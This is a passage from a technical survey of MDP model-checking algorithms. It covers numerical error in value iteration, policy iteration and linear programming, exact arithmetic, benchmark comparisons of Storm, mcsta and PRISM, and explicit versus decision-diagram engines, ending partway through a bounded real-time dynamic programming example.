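| $10^{-8}$ | 25 | $1.5 \cdot 10^{-8}$ | $7.5 \cdot 10^{-9}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 28 | $1.9 \cdot 10^{-9}$ | $9.3 \cdot 10^{-10}$ |

Gurobi accepts no tolerance below $10^{-9}$. No setting is safe for every model, since for any tolerance a large enough $n$ gives a wrong result. On less artificial benchmarks, a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ removed all the wrong results, but tightening the tolerance did not always help. HiGHS gave no wrong results at $10^{-6}$ but two at $10^{-7}$.

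Policy iteration is also sensitive to this tiny difference. If it starts on $M_{20}$ with the policy that jumps in every state, it first switches the states of the positive chain to moving, one per round, beginning next to the target. In round 20 it must switch state 0, which improves the value by only $2^{-21}$, and one more round of switches then leads to the optimum. With exact arithmetic, policy iteration therefore takes 21 rounds, compared with 14 million for interval iteration. If the policy evaluation is slightly inaccurate, however, the algorithm can miss the switch in state 0 and stop at a suboptimal policy.

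A sound method for evaluating the policies doesn't remove the danger. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that policy iteration can be off by more than $\varepsilon$ even if every evaluation is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. Their example has a start state with two actions:

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | left | $u$ with 1 |
| start | right | $w$ with 1 |
| $u$ | the only one | target with 0.1, dead end with 0.9 |
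| $w$ | the only one | target with $\delta/2$, dead end with $\delta/2$, start with $1-\delta$ |

Always going right reaches the target with probability 0.5, because the run keeps returning to the start until it ends, and both endings are equally likely. Going left reaches it with probability only 0.1.

Let $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 2 \cdot 10^{-6}$, and suppose the algorithm starts with "left". The exact values are then 0.1 for $u$ and 0.1000008 for $w$, so the algorithm should switch to "right". But an evaluation that is accurate to within $10^{-6}$ may return 0.100001 for $u$ and the exact value for $w$, which makes "right" look slightly worse. The algorithm then stops and reports about 0.1, an error 400,000 times as large as $\varepsilon$.

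One remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action, and to choose an action only when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. This works unless two actions have exactly the same value, in which case their bounds always overlap.

### Rational numbers and directed rounding

If all probabilities in a model are fractions, so are the values, and a tool can compute with numerators and denominators of unlimited length. It has to read 0.1 as 1/10, since a binary floating-point number can only approximate 0.1. Hartmanns and colleagues report that Storm's exact engine solves $M_n$ correctly, though more slowly. One reason is that the numerators and denominators grow with $n$. In $M_{20}$ the maximum from state 1 is 1,048,577/1,572,864, and each increase of $n$ by two quadruples the denominator.

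Policy iteration suits exact arithmetic because it needs only a linear-equation solver that works with fractions. In Storm, it solved more benchmark instances with exact LU decomposition than with the floating-point version. Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that rounding errors may cause needless switches between policies. The linear-programming solver Z3 always computes exactly and is very slow. SoPlex, another such solver, has an exact mode that begins with floating-point numbers, which usually saves time but leads to crashes on numerically difficult models.

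Rational search obtains exact results from value iteration. It takes an approximate value for each state, finds the nearby fraction with the smallest denominator, and checks whether these fractions solve the Bellman equations exactly. If they do not, it continues iterating and tries again with more digits. Suppose value iteration places the expected number of steps under "always $a$" between 3.0356 and 3.0358. The simplest fraction in this range is 85/28. The same step gives 45/28 for $s_1$, and both values satisfy the equations.

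The check proves the result only if the equations have a single solution, so the tool first has to collapse end components. In the tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, rational search was the slowest variant of value iteration.

Directed rounding takes less computation than exact arithmetic because it keeps ordinary floating-point numbers. An upper bound of 1/3 stored to three digits would normally be rounded to 0.333, which is too low to be an upper bound. Processors can also be set to round up, which gives 0.334, or to round down. Interval iteration that rounds its lower estimates down and its upper estimates up encloses the true value despite rounding errors. The verified implementation by Kohlen and colleagues works this way. On models where the iteration converges very slowly, the two estimates may stop approaching each other before they are as close as the user asked, but the interval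 still contains the true value.

Some tools can also output a certificate, a set of numbers from which a separate and simpler program can check the result.

### Warm starts

Value iteration often finds a very good policy long before it yields any guarantee about that policy, so a tool can use its results to initialize an exact method. In the running example, the first round gives 0.5 for $s_0$ and 0.6 for $s_1$. Action $a$ then has value $0.7 \cdot 0.6 + 0.3 \cdot 0.5 = 0.57$, which is more than 0.5. Policy iteration can therefore start with $a$ and needs one evaluation instead of two. For a linear program, the estimates from below can serve as lower bounds on the variables. A poor starting policy or estimate makes an exact method slower, but the result is still correct.

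In *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, Giro (2012) passes the policy itself to an exact simplex solver. The solver starts at the point corresponding to the policy, as in the table of slacks above. If the policy is optimal, the solver only has to compute this point in exact arithmetic and confirm that no slack is negative. If not, it continues from there to the optimum. For maximum probabilities, the policy must reach the target with positive probability from every state where some policy can, because otherwise the equations for its point have no unique solution. A policy that always waits in $s_0$ fails this condition.

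In Giro's experiments with the dual simplex method, computing the exact solution took less time than the value iteration that had produced the policy. The exact step is worthwhile because value iteration can miss the optimal policy, as it did on one of the models with every stopping threshold that a 64-bit floating-point number can represent.

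## Choosing a solution algorithm from benchmark evidence

Linear programming solves undiscounted MDPs in polynomial time, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponential time. Yet every tool in QComp, a competition between probabilistic model checkers, uses some variant of value iteration by default. Hartmanns and colleagues ran the experiments in their practitioner's guide to test whether the field had focused on the wrong family of algorithms. They found that it had not for most models, but they also found a set of 200 models on which value iteration is a poor choice.

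### How the experiment worked

Hartmanns and colleagues ran Storm, mcsta and ten linear-programming solvers with 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes per run. They counted a result as wrong if it differed from a known reference value by more than 0.1% of that value. Value iteration ran with a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$, so a wrong result was off by more than a thousand times the tolerance.

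The main benchmark set contains 80 instances, each consisting of a model, its parameter values and a query. Fifty come from the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*, 18 are grid worlds, and 12 come from a collection of models with large end components. Trial runs on a larger pool identified 144 instances on which at least one algorithm needed more than 5 seconds and at least one finished within 120 seconds. Hartmanns and colleagues then thinned these out by hand, partly to stop a few models from dominating. Reference values exist for 71 of the 80 instances, so errors on the other nine would go unnoticed.

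The study covers only models small enough to store every state explicitly in memory. It leaves out symbolic engines and methods that explore only part of the state space, and its running times exclude model construction. If a tool spends most of its time on construction, changing the solver will save little time overall.

### Results on the 80 instances

The linear-programming solvers in this table ran without optimisations such as warm starts.

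| Method or solver | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Rational search (exact) | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
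| Mosek | mcsta | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| CPLEX | mcsta | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| Glop | mcsta | 19 | 0 | 61 |
| SoPlex | Storm | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| SoPlex (exact) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| GLPK | Storm | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| lp_solve | mcsta | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| Z3 (exact) | Storm | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Plain value iteration was the fastest method overall, but of the 71 instances with a reference value, it got 7% wrong in Storm and 10% wrong in mcsta. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary models, because Hartmanns and colleagues deliberately included cases on which some algorithms fail. In Storm, optimistic and interval iteration took longer but gave three more correct answers than plain value iteration, so there is little reason to use the plain version for a safety claim.

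None of the sound variants of value iteration was consistently the fastest. Earlier papers had found sound and optimistic value iteration clearly faster than interval iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that those results came from inefficient implementations or a different choice of benchmarks. In their data, switching from Storm to mcsta changed the running time about as much as switching variants.

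Tuning improved linear programming, but it was still slower than the other methods on almost every instance. Gurobi solved 49 instances with 4 threads and 55 with 16, and warm starts and solving the components in order generally helped too. Despite its polynomial time bound, Gurobi's interior-point method solved only 42 instances, while its dual simplex method solved 47.

The performance of policy iteration depends heavily on how the tool sets it up. With exact arithmetic, it solved 27 instances when it treated each model as a whole, and 50 when it worked through the strongly connected components in order. Starting from a policy found by value iteration helped on almost every instance. With this warm start, policy iteration was one of the two best all-round methods, along with optimistic value iteration. Both were still far slower than using the fastest method for each instance.

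Some standard optimisations sometimes slowed the tools down. Solving components in order sped up optimistic value iteration in Storm but made plain value iteration more than 30 times slower on several models, perhaps because Storm handles large numbers of small components inefficiently. In mcsta, the graph searches for states with probability 0 or 1 slowed down some runs, but they are still needed where correctness depends on them.

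### Models on which value iteration fails

The 200 exceptions come from runtime monitoring. A monitor observes a system in operation and estimates the risk of letting it continue. Because it observes only part of the system's state, it needs the conditional probability of the risk given the observations so far. The models unroll the system along a history of 50 to 1,000 observations. A run that no longer fits the history returns to the initial state, so the models contain many transitions back to that state.

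Suppose the history has 100 observations and a run matches each one with probability 0.8. The run then matches the whole history with probability $0.8^{100}$, or about $2 \cdot 10^{-10}$, so it restarts about five billion times on average. Each round of value iteration accounts for only one more step of the run, so the usual stopping test stops it far too early, as it does on $M_n$.

On this set, policy iteration and linear programming clearly beat the methods based on value iteration, and plain value iteration returned many wrong results. Policy iteration performs better because it solves the equations for the whole loop simultaneously.

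Models like these often come from a program that translates another problem into an MDP and then calls a model checker. Hartmanns and colleagues warn that if a new translation runs faster than an old one, the old one may simply have produced models that suit the default solver badly.

### State order, hardware and choice of benchmarks

Storm and mcsta number the states in breadth-first order from the initial state and update them in reverse order, so that new values spread quickly from the target towards the initial state. When Hartmanns and colleagues shuffled the states, value iteration became 2 to 8 times slower. Policy iteration solved nine fewer instances with shuffled states, and it performed best in forward order. Shuffling affected linear programming least. A model imported from another program as a bare list of states may therefore be slow to solve merely because of how its states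 are ordered.

To test the effect of hardware, they ran six configurations on machines between one and nine years old. The overall picture was the same on every machine, but individual comparisons varied. Often there were more than ten instances on which two algorithms differed by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another. Running Storm inside a software container did not itself slow it down, but compiling it to run on many kinds of processor noticeably changed the times for policy iteration.

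Demonstrating a small speedup therefore requires a large and varied set of benchmarks. Chatterjee and colleagues, for example, tested value iteration with guessing on instances from the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set*. The guide did not test that method, so neither study shows how it performs on the monitoring models.

The choice of benchmarks can reverse a ranking. When Hartmanns and colleagues compared Gurobi's settings on the *Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* for the 2023 version of the guide, the primal simplex method solved the fewest instances, but it solved the most on the newer set of 80.

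### The QComp competitions

*On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports on QComp 2020. Nine tools took part, with 30 minutes for each of 100 instances from the same benchmark collection. The competition had separate tracks for different levels of precision. The table shows how many instances the main tools solved correctly in each track with default settings, counting only instances supported by every tool compared in that track.

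| Permitted relative error | Instances | mcsta | PRISM | Storm, fixed engine | Storm, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-14}$, allowing for rounding | 67 | 44 | did not enter | 34 | 45 |
| $10^{-6}$, guaranteed | 43 | 33 | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| $10^{-3}$, no guarantee needed | 41 | 30 | 38 | 36 | 41 |

Storm's lead came from choosing its engine automatically. A decision tree uses features of the model description, such as the number of parallel components, to select one of four engines. According to *Competing with Probabilities* (Hartmanns, 2021), Storm's developers trained this tree on the QComp benchmarks themselves. They limited it to four options to avoid over-fitting, but the results may still overstate how well it chooses for an unfamiliar model.

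In the track with a guaranteed error of $10^{-6}$, the only wrong result came from Storm with a fixed engine. The sound methods in mcsta gave several wrong results in the guide's experiments but none in this track, probably because the competition's benchmarks have few if any large end components.

Simulation did well in the competition when low precision was enough. The simulator modes solved 27 Markov chain instances with a permitted error of 5%, more than 20 of them within a few seconds, but only 19 with a permitted error of 0.1%. Simulation may be the quickest way to get a rough estimate for a Markov chain, unless the event is rare.

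*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, which appears to be the latest and turned to harder problems, including LTL, stochastic games and partial observation. Abate (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models*, reports on a separate, continuing competition for continuous and hybrid state spaces. For ordinary reachability and expected rewards, the practitioner's guide is therefore more recent evidence than any competition.

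### A procedure for choosing and checking a solver

The following steps suit a model that fits into memory and a query about a reachability probability or an expected reward.

1. **Start with optimistic value iteration in Storm.** Solve the components in order, and collapse end components if the query is for a maximum probability or a minimum expected reward. Ask for a relative error if the probability may be small. Interval iteration is an equally good first choice.
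2. **Switch if the method runs out of time.** Try policy iteration next, with a warm start from value iteration, and then Gurobi with a warm start. If most runs of the model return to the initial state many times before they end, begin with policy iteration.
3. **Check the result with a different kind of algorithm.** A second tool guards against programming errors, but the same algorithm can fail in both tools, as plain value iteration does on $M_{20}$. Exact policy iteration is the best check where it is fast enough, as it was on 50 of the 80 instances. If it is too slow, run it on a smaller version of the model, which at least tests the settings.
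4. **Tune for speed only if the same kind of model comes up repeatedly.** Hartmanns and colleagues suggest timing four configurations: plain value iteration and policy iteration with GMRES in Storm, and interval iteration and a reduced form of plain value iteration in mcsta. The reduced form first merges states that are certain to lead to the same state.

The four configurations in step 4 are fast but can return wrong results. Three of them give no guarantee of accuracy, and the fourth, interval iteration in mcsta, returned wrong results in the guide's own tests. The study's speed comparison counts wrong results as failures, but a user without a reference value cannot identify them. Users should therefore check any result that matters with a sound method.

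A report of a single result should name the tool and its version, the algorithm, the preprocessing steps, and the type and size of the permitted error. It should also say whether that error is guaranteed and which second method confirmed the result. A comparison of algorithms should also give the processor, memory, number of threads, time limit, rule for selecting benchmarks, and number of wrong results, and say whether the times include building the model. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend repeating such a comparison on different hardware unless the differences are enormous or the benchmark set is at least as large as theirs. They published their log files, tools, benchmarks and scripts as *Benchmark Data for The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2024), so others can rerun the experiments or add a new algorithm.

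## Storing the model: explicit states or decision diagrams

An explicit engine builds and stores each state and transition of a model individually in memory, and all the solvers compared in the previous section work on models stored this way. A symbolic engine instead stores the model as decision diagrams, which can describe billions of states in a few hundred kilobytes if the model is regular enough.

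### Explicit storage

An explicit engine numbers states in the order it finds them and keeps them in a table. In the running example, $s_0$, $s_1$, goal and fail become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The transitions go into a sparse matrix, which leaves out the zeros. For an MDP the matrix has one row per action, and four arrays describe it:

| Array | Contents for the running example |
|---|---|
| First row of each state | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
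| First entry of each row | 0, 2, 4, 7, 8 |
| Column of each entry | 0, 1; 2, 3; 0, 2, 3; 2; 3 |
| Probability of each entry | 0.3, 0.7; 0.5, 0.5; 0.2, 0.6, 0.2; 1; 1 |

To update $s_0$, the engine reads rows 0 and 1, multiplies each probability by the current value of the state in its column, adds the products in each row, and keeps the larger sum. The values form another array, with one number per state, and most methods need at least two such arrays.

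*Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker) gives the memory needed to store a Markov chain as a sparse matrix as 12 bytes per transition plus 4 per state. A highly regular model therefore takes as much memory as an irregular one with the same number of states and transitions.

### From a matrix to a diagram

Suppose a workshop has two machines, each idle (0) or busy (1). In every step, a fair coin selects one machine, which then switches from idle to busy or back. The transition matrix is:

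| From \ to | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Let $x_1x_2$ be the bits of the current state and $y_1y_2$ those of the next. The matrix is then a function from four bits to a number, and we can build its diagram by splitting on one bit at a time, in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$.

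1. The bits $x_1$ and $y_1$ select a quarter of the matrix. The upper left and lower right quarters are the same block, $F$, in which the second machine switches. The other two quarters are both the block $S$, in which it stays as it is. We store each block once.
2. The bit $x_2$ selects a row of the block. The rows of $F$ are $(0, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. Those of $S$ are the same two rows in the opposite order, so we need only two rows in total.
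3. The bit $y_2$ selects a number from the row, either 0 or 0.5.

The resulting graph has nine nodes, with one for $x_1$, two for each of the other bits and two leaves. To find the probability of moving from 01 to 11, we follow $x_1=0$, $y_1=1$, $x_2=1$ and $y_2=1$. This leads through the upper half of the matrix to $S$, to its second row and finally to 0.5.

A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) is a graph in which each inner node tests one bit and has two children, every path tests the bits in the same order, and the leaves hold numbers. Merging identical nodes keeps the diagram small, as does removing any node whose two children are the same, since its bit makes no difference. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is an MTBDD whose only leaves are 0 and 1. It can represent a set of states, with 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others.

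The savings grow with the size of the model. If there are $n$ machines and each step selects one of them with equal probability, the diagram has $6n-3$ nodes. For 20 machines, 117 nodes represent about a million states and 21 million transitions. PRISM uses 20 bytes per node, so the diagram takes about 2 KB, while the sparse matrix takes about 256 MB.

PRISM's symbolic engines build the diagram from the model file without writing out the full matrix first. They translate each module into a diagram and combine the results, using extra bits to number the actions of an MDP. The combined diagram usually includes unreachable states, which the engines then find and remove.

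### Reachability and multiplication

To find the reachable states, the engine needs one BDD for the states found so far and another for the pairs of states with a transition between them. It takes the logical "and" of the two, which keeps only the transitions that start in a state already found. It then removes the bits for each pair's first state, which leaves the set of successors, and adds these to the states found so far. It repeats this until it finds no new states.

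In the workshop with 20 machines, all idle at the start, the first round adds the 20 states with one busy machine and the second adds the 190 states with two. After 20 rounds the set contains all 1,048,576 states, and its diagram is the single leaf 1. The final comparison is also quick, because each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given order of the bits. The graph searches for probabilities of 0 and 1 and symbolic MEC algorithms such as INTERLEAVE use the same operations.

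Value iteration also needs matrix-vector multiplication, which follows the block structure. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the two halves of the vector, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} F & S\\ S & F\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v_0\\ v_1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Fv_0+Sv_1\\ Sv_0+Fv_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The engine computes each smaller product in the same way and saves the results in a table. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are equal, it needs two products instead of four. For an MDP, it multiplies once per action and then takes the maximum or minimum for each state.

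Solvers that modify the matrix don't suit decision diagrams. Miner and Parker explain in *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems* that Gaussian elimination changes individual rows and entries, which destroys the repeated blocks. The simplex method has the same drawback.

### Variable order

The order in which a diagram tests the bits can decide whether it fits into memory. For example, the identity matrix describes a component that stays unchanged while another one moves. *On the use of MTBDDs for performability analysis and verification* (Hermanns, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2002) shows that the diagram for this matrix needs $3n+2$ nodes for $n$ bits if it tests them in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on.

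If all the $x$ bits come first, the number of nodes rises to $3\cdot 2^n - 1$. The diagram has to check that every $y$ bit equals its $x$ bit, so after the last $x$ bit it needs a separate node for each of the $2^n$ combinations of $x$ values. For 20 bits, the two orders give 62 and 3,145,727 nodes.

PRISM always interleaves the bits of the current and next state, but the user chooses the order of modules and variables in the model file. For example, suppose each of 20 senders must agree with its own receiver on one bit. The set of states where all of them agree takes 62 nodes if the file lists each sender next to its receiver, and over three million if it lists all the senders first.

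Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so tools use heuristics. Klein, Baier and colleagues added a heuristic called group sifting to PRISM (*Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM*, 2016). It moves one block of bits through every possible position, leaves it where the diagram is smallest, and continues with the next block. Their program then rewrites the model file in the new order and rebuilds the model, so later runs can start from the reordered file.

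The heuristic for reordering the diagram's variables was tested on 208 instances from PRISM's benchmark suite. For a model of a signalling pathway in cells, the diagram shrank from 1,478,511 nodes to 96,718, and the time to build it fell from 174 seconds to 2. For several instances of the Crowds anonymity protocol, however, building took much longer after reordering. The heuristic had optimised the diagram of the reachable states, but PRISM first has to build larger diagrams that include unreachable states, and the new order did not suit those.

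Users can also let the heuristic separate the bits of a variable, move variables out of their modules, or both. On every instance, at least one of these variants shrank the diagram, but none was always the best. Using both options shrank the diagram for one queueing network by 64%, while plain reordering did not shrink it at all. For a small model of a computer cluster, using both shrank the diagram by only 8%, compared with 46% for plain reordering.

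A smaller diagram does not always make the analysis much faster. On a server model with 442 million states, reordering the variables removed 73% of the nodes but cut the query time by only 23%. On a job-scheduling model, removing 78% of the nodes cut the time from about twelve hours to one.

### Too many different numbers

For questions that only need graph searches, symbolic methods have handled structured models with more than $10^{30}$ states. Computing probabilities is harder because the value vector must also fit into a diagram, which needs a separate leaf for every distinct number in the vector.

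Suppose we want the expected number of steps until all 20 machines in the workshop are busy. If each step is equally likely to select any machine, this number depends only on how many machines are busy now. The vector of expected numbers for all states therefore has 21 different values, and its decision diagram has 231 nodes.

If each machine has a different probability of selection, the matrix still needs only 651 nodes, but in general no two states have the same expected number of steps. With two machines and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the values are 0 if both are busy, 2.43 if only the first is idle, 4.33 if only the second is idle, and 4.76 if both are idle. With 20 machines, the diagram for these values has over a million leaves and about as many inner nodes. It takes roughly five times the memory of an ordinary array and is slower to read and change.

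A vector can also become irregular during iteration even if the final values are regular. In the running example, the true values of $s_0$ and $s_1$ are both 0.75, but value iteration from below gives them different estimates in every round after the start.

Decision diagrams can make computation drastically slower. Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured a model of a manufacturing system with only 58,400 states. One iteration took 45.5 seconds with diagrams and 0.04 seconds with a sparse matrix, although the diagram of the matrix took up only 48 KB. Miner and Parker describe an earlier project that computed long-run probabilities for circuits with up to $10^{27}$ states, but its researchers had to round small values to zero to keep the vectors manageable, which is unacceptable when analysing a rare failure.

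### Diagrams for the matrix, arrays for the values

PRISM's default engine, hybrid, stores the matrix as an MTBDD but keeps the state values in arrays. To multiply the matrix by a vector, it follows every path from the root to a nonzero leaf. Each path represents one entry of the matrix, and the bits along it give the row and column.

The bits also encode unreachable states, which would leave gaps in the arrays. The engine therefore labels each node with the number of reachable rows or columns that a path skips when it takes the branch for 1. Adding up these numbers gives positions that count only reachable states.

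Following every path in every round is slow, so the engine replaces the lowest levels of the diagram with small sparse matrices, which by default can use up to 1,024 KB. On the manufacturing system with five jobs, this reduced the time per round from 24.4 to 3.1 seconds.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the engines in the early 2000s on a machine with 1 GB of memory. The last three columns give seconds per round, and a dash means the engine produced no result.

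| Model | States | MTBDD of matrix (KB) | Sparse matrix (KB) | MTBDD engine | Sparse engine | Hybrid engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 3 jobs | 58,400 | 48 | 5,459 | 45.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Manufacturing, 5 jobs | 2,546,432 | 123 | 296,588 | – | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| Manufacturing, 7 jobs | 41,644,800 | 186 | too large | – | – | 61.9 |
| Self-stabilising ring, 15 processes | 32,768 | 16 | 168,279 | 13.2 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
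| Self-stabilising ring, 19 processes | 524,288 | 26 | too large | 803 | – | 66.2 |
| Coin protocol, 6 processes | 2,376,448 | 84 | 93,948 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 3.02 |
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | 5,179,854,848 | 291 | too large | 8.38 | – | – |

The hybrid engine roughly matched the sparse engine's speed on the first two families and handled larger models. The fully symbolic engine did best on the coin protocol, in which processes toss coins to reach agreement. This model has few distinct probabilities and its value vectors stay regular, so the symbolic engine could handle five billion states, while the other engines could not store the vector.

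Miner and Parker estimate that storing only the matrix symbolically allows models about ten times as large. The gain is limited because the value arrays still take up memory. In the manufacturing system with five jobs, the sparse matrix takes about 119 bytes per state and two value arrays take another 16. Even if the matrix took no space, the same memory would hold only about eight times as many states, so a more compact diagram for the matrix adds little.

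### The engines of PRISM and Storm

Both tools offer several combinations of diagrams and arrays, but they use some of the same names for different things.

| Storage | PRISM engine | Storm engine |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit throughout | explicit | sparse |
| Diagrams for building, sparse matrix for solving | sparse | hybrid, dd-to-sparse |
| Diagram for the matrix, arrays for the values | hybrid | none |
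| Diagrams throughout | MTBDD | dd |

Storm's hybrid engine converts only the part of the model relevant to the query. Its dd-to-sparse engine converts the whole model, which helps when there are several queries. Storm can use either of two decision diagram libraries. Sylvan spreads large operations over several processor cores, while CUDD is generally faster for many small operations.

Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, ran these engines on 96 of the QComp instances, with a limit of 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per instance. The sparse engine solved 73. The hybrid engine solved 67 and did not support 11 others, while the dd engine solved 40 and did not support 42. Each engine solved between 74% and 79% of the instances it supported. The engines complement one another, since some instances could be solved only with diagrams.

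Storm solved 84 benchmarks when it chose the engine automatically, compared with 87 if it had always chosen the best tested configuration for each benchmark. Its developers trained the automatic choice on these same benchmarks.

### Removing states during exploration

Hahn and Hartmanns (2020), in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, avoid storing a value for every state. "Symblicit" combines "symbolic" and "explicit". Their method explores a Markov chain twice:

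1. The first exploration stores the visited states in an MTBDD, together with the number of predecessors of each state. These are small whole numbers with few distinct values, so the diagram usually stays compact.
2. The second exploration stores states and transitions explicitly. As soon as it has explored a state and all its predecessors, it removes the state and connects the predecessors directly to the successors.

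In the running example under the policy "always $a$", removing $s_1$ replaces the transition from $s_0$ to $s_1$ with three new ones: to goal with probability $0.7\cdot 0.6 = 0.42$, to fail with 0.14, and back to $s_0$ with 0.14. The total probability of staying in $s_0$ is now 0.44. Dividing the other two probabilities by $1 - 0.44$ removes this loop and gives 0.75 for goal and 0.25 for fail. The method does not iterate, so it has no stopping test that could fail, but rounding errors remain.

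On a chemical reaction model with a billion states, the method never held more than five explicit states and used about 25 MB of memory, but it ran for more than five hours. The states of this model form a line, which is ideal for the method, so a file-transfer protocol with 426 million states is a better test. On that model, the method held at most 1,340 explicit states, used 41 MB and took two and a half hours.

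The method worked badly on Crowds. A model with about 350,000 states needed 10.7 GB, because up to 17,824 states and 89,120 transitions had to be in memory at once. An explicit engine could easily handle a model of that size. The method thus saves memory only if the exploration can finish with most states soon after reaching them.

### Choosing an engine

Decision diagrams suit models made of many similar components with few distinct probabilities and rewards. *Computation engines*, part of the PRISM manual, says that the MTBDD engine often works well for MDPs but much less often for continuous-time chains, which tend to contain many different rates. It recommends the explicit engine for models imported as a list of states, and for models with a huge number of possible variable combinations, only a small fraction of which are reachable.

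A good test is to build a few small versions of the model and compare the number of states with the number of decision diagram nodes, both of which appear in PRISM's log. If each added component multiplies the number of states but adds only about the same number of nodes each time, a symbolic engine can probably build the full model.

An engine that stores a model compactly may still solve it slowly. Klein and colleagues compared engines on queries for the smallest budget that guarantees a given probability of success, which require hundreds of rounds of computation. For a self-stabilising algorithm with 262,143 states, the MTBDD for the matrix had only 993 nodes, but the MTBDD engine took 2,240 seconds and the explicit engine took 64. For a leader-election protocol with 19 million states, the MTBDD engine was faster, at 1,471 seconds against 2,525, mainly because the explicit engine took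 so long to build the model. With one more process and 168 million states, only the symbolic engines finished.

The point at which a run gets stuck usually indicates what to change:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit engine finds new states until memory runs out | too many states | a symbolic engine, if the model is regular |
| A symbolic engine builds slowly although few states are reachable | poor variable order, or large diagrams for unreachable states | another order of modules, or the explicit engine |
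| The model builds quickly, but each round takes longer than the last | the diagram of the value vector is growing | PRISM's hybrid or sparse engine |
| The model builds quickly, but the hybrid engine runs out of memory | too many states for the value arrays | the MTBDD engine, or a smaller model |

A single option, such as `-explicit` or `-mtbdd`, selects one of PRISM's four main engines, which should all return the same result with the same algorithm and settings. The symbolic engines use CUDD, which by default compares stored numbers with a precision of $10^{-15}$, so a query about an event with a smaller probability needs a smaller value of `-cuddepsilon`.

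## Exploring only part of the state space

The engines of the previous section account for every reachable state, either individually or as part of a diagram. In many models, most of these states describe combinations of failures that rarely occur. A tool can leave them out and still guarantee its result. If every policy enters some part of the model with probability at most $10^{-7}$, the behaviour there can change a reachability probability by at most $10^{-7}$.

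### Bounded real-time dynamic programming

McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon published bounded real-time dynamic programming in 2005 for planning problems. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to model checking. Like interval iteration, the method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each state, but it updates only the states that its simulations visit. An unseen state has the bounds 0 and 1. To find a maximum probability, the tool repeats these steps:

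1. Simulate a run from the initial state. In each state, take the action with the highest upper bound, then move to a successor whose bounds are still far apart.
2. End the run at a target or a dead end, or when continuing would bring no new information.
3. Go back along the run from its last state to its first, and apply a Bellman update to both bounds of each state.
4. Stop if the bounds of the initial state differ by less than $\varepsilon$.

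The tool computes successors from the model description only when it needs them, so it never stores the parts that no simulation comes near.

Choosing the action with the highest upper bound makes progress whether or not that action is good, because the updates raise a good action's lower bound and reduce a bad action's upper bound. Once an action's upper bound is below the lower bound of another action in the same state, the tool can ignore the first action, however many states it can lead to.

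Suppose that in the running example, a defect is occasionally discovered after calibration. From $s_1$, the machine now moves with probability $10^{-7}$ to $r$, the first of ten million states that describe a repair procedure, and the probability of moving directly to fail is lower by the same amount. We want the maximum probability of reaching goal, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. We choose the successor with the largest product of its probability and the gap between its bounds. We end a simulation when it revisits a state.

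Initially, action $a$ has an upper bound of 1 and $b$ has 0.5, so the first simulation takes $a$. The products are 0.7 for $s_1$ and 0.3 for $s_0$, so it moves to $s_1$. There the products are 0.2 for $s_0$, $10^{-7}$ for $r$, and 0 for goal and fail, whose values are known, so the simulation returns to $s_0$ and ends. Updating $s_1$ gives it the bounds 0.6 and 0.8. For $s_0$, the lower bound becomes 0.5, because of $b$, and the upper bound becomes $0.7 \cdot 0.8 + 0.3 \cdot 1 = 0.86$.

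| Simulations | $s_1$ lower | $s_1$ upper | $s_0$ lower | $s_0$ upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.772 | 0.64 | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.760 | 0.702 | 0.771 |
| 17 | 0.7499998 | 0.7500002 | 0.7499995 | 0.7500003 |

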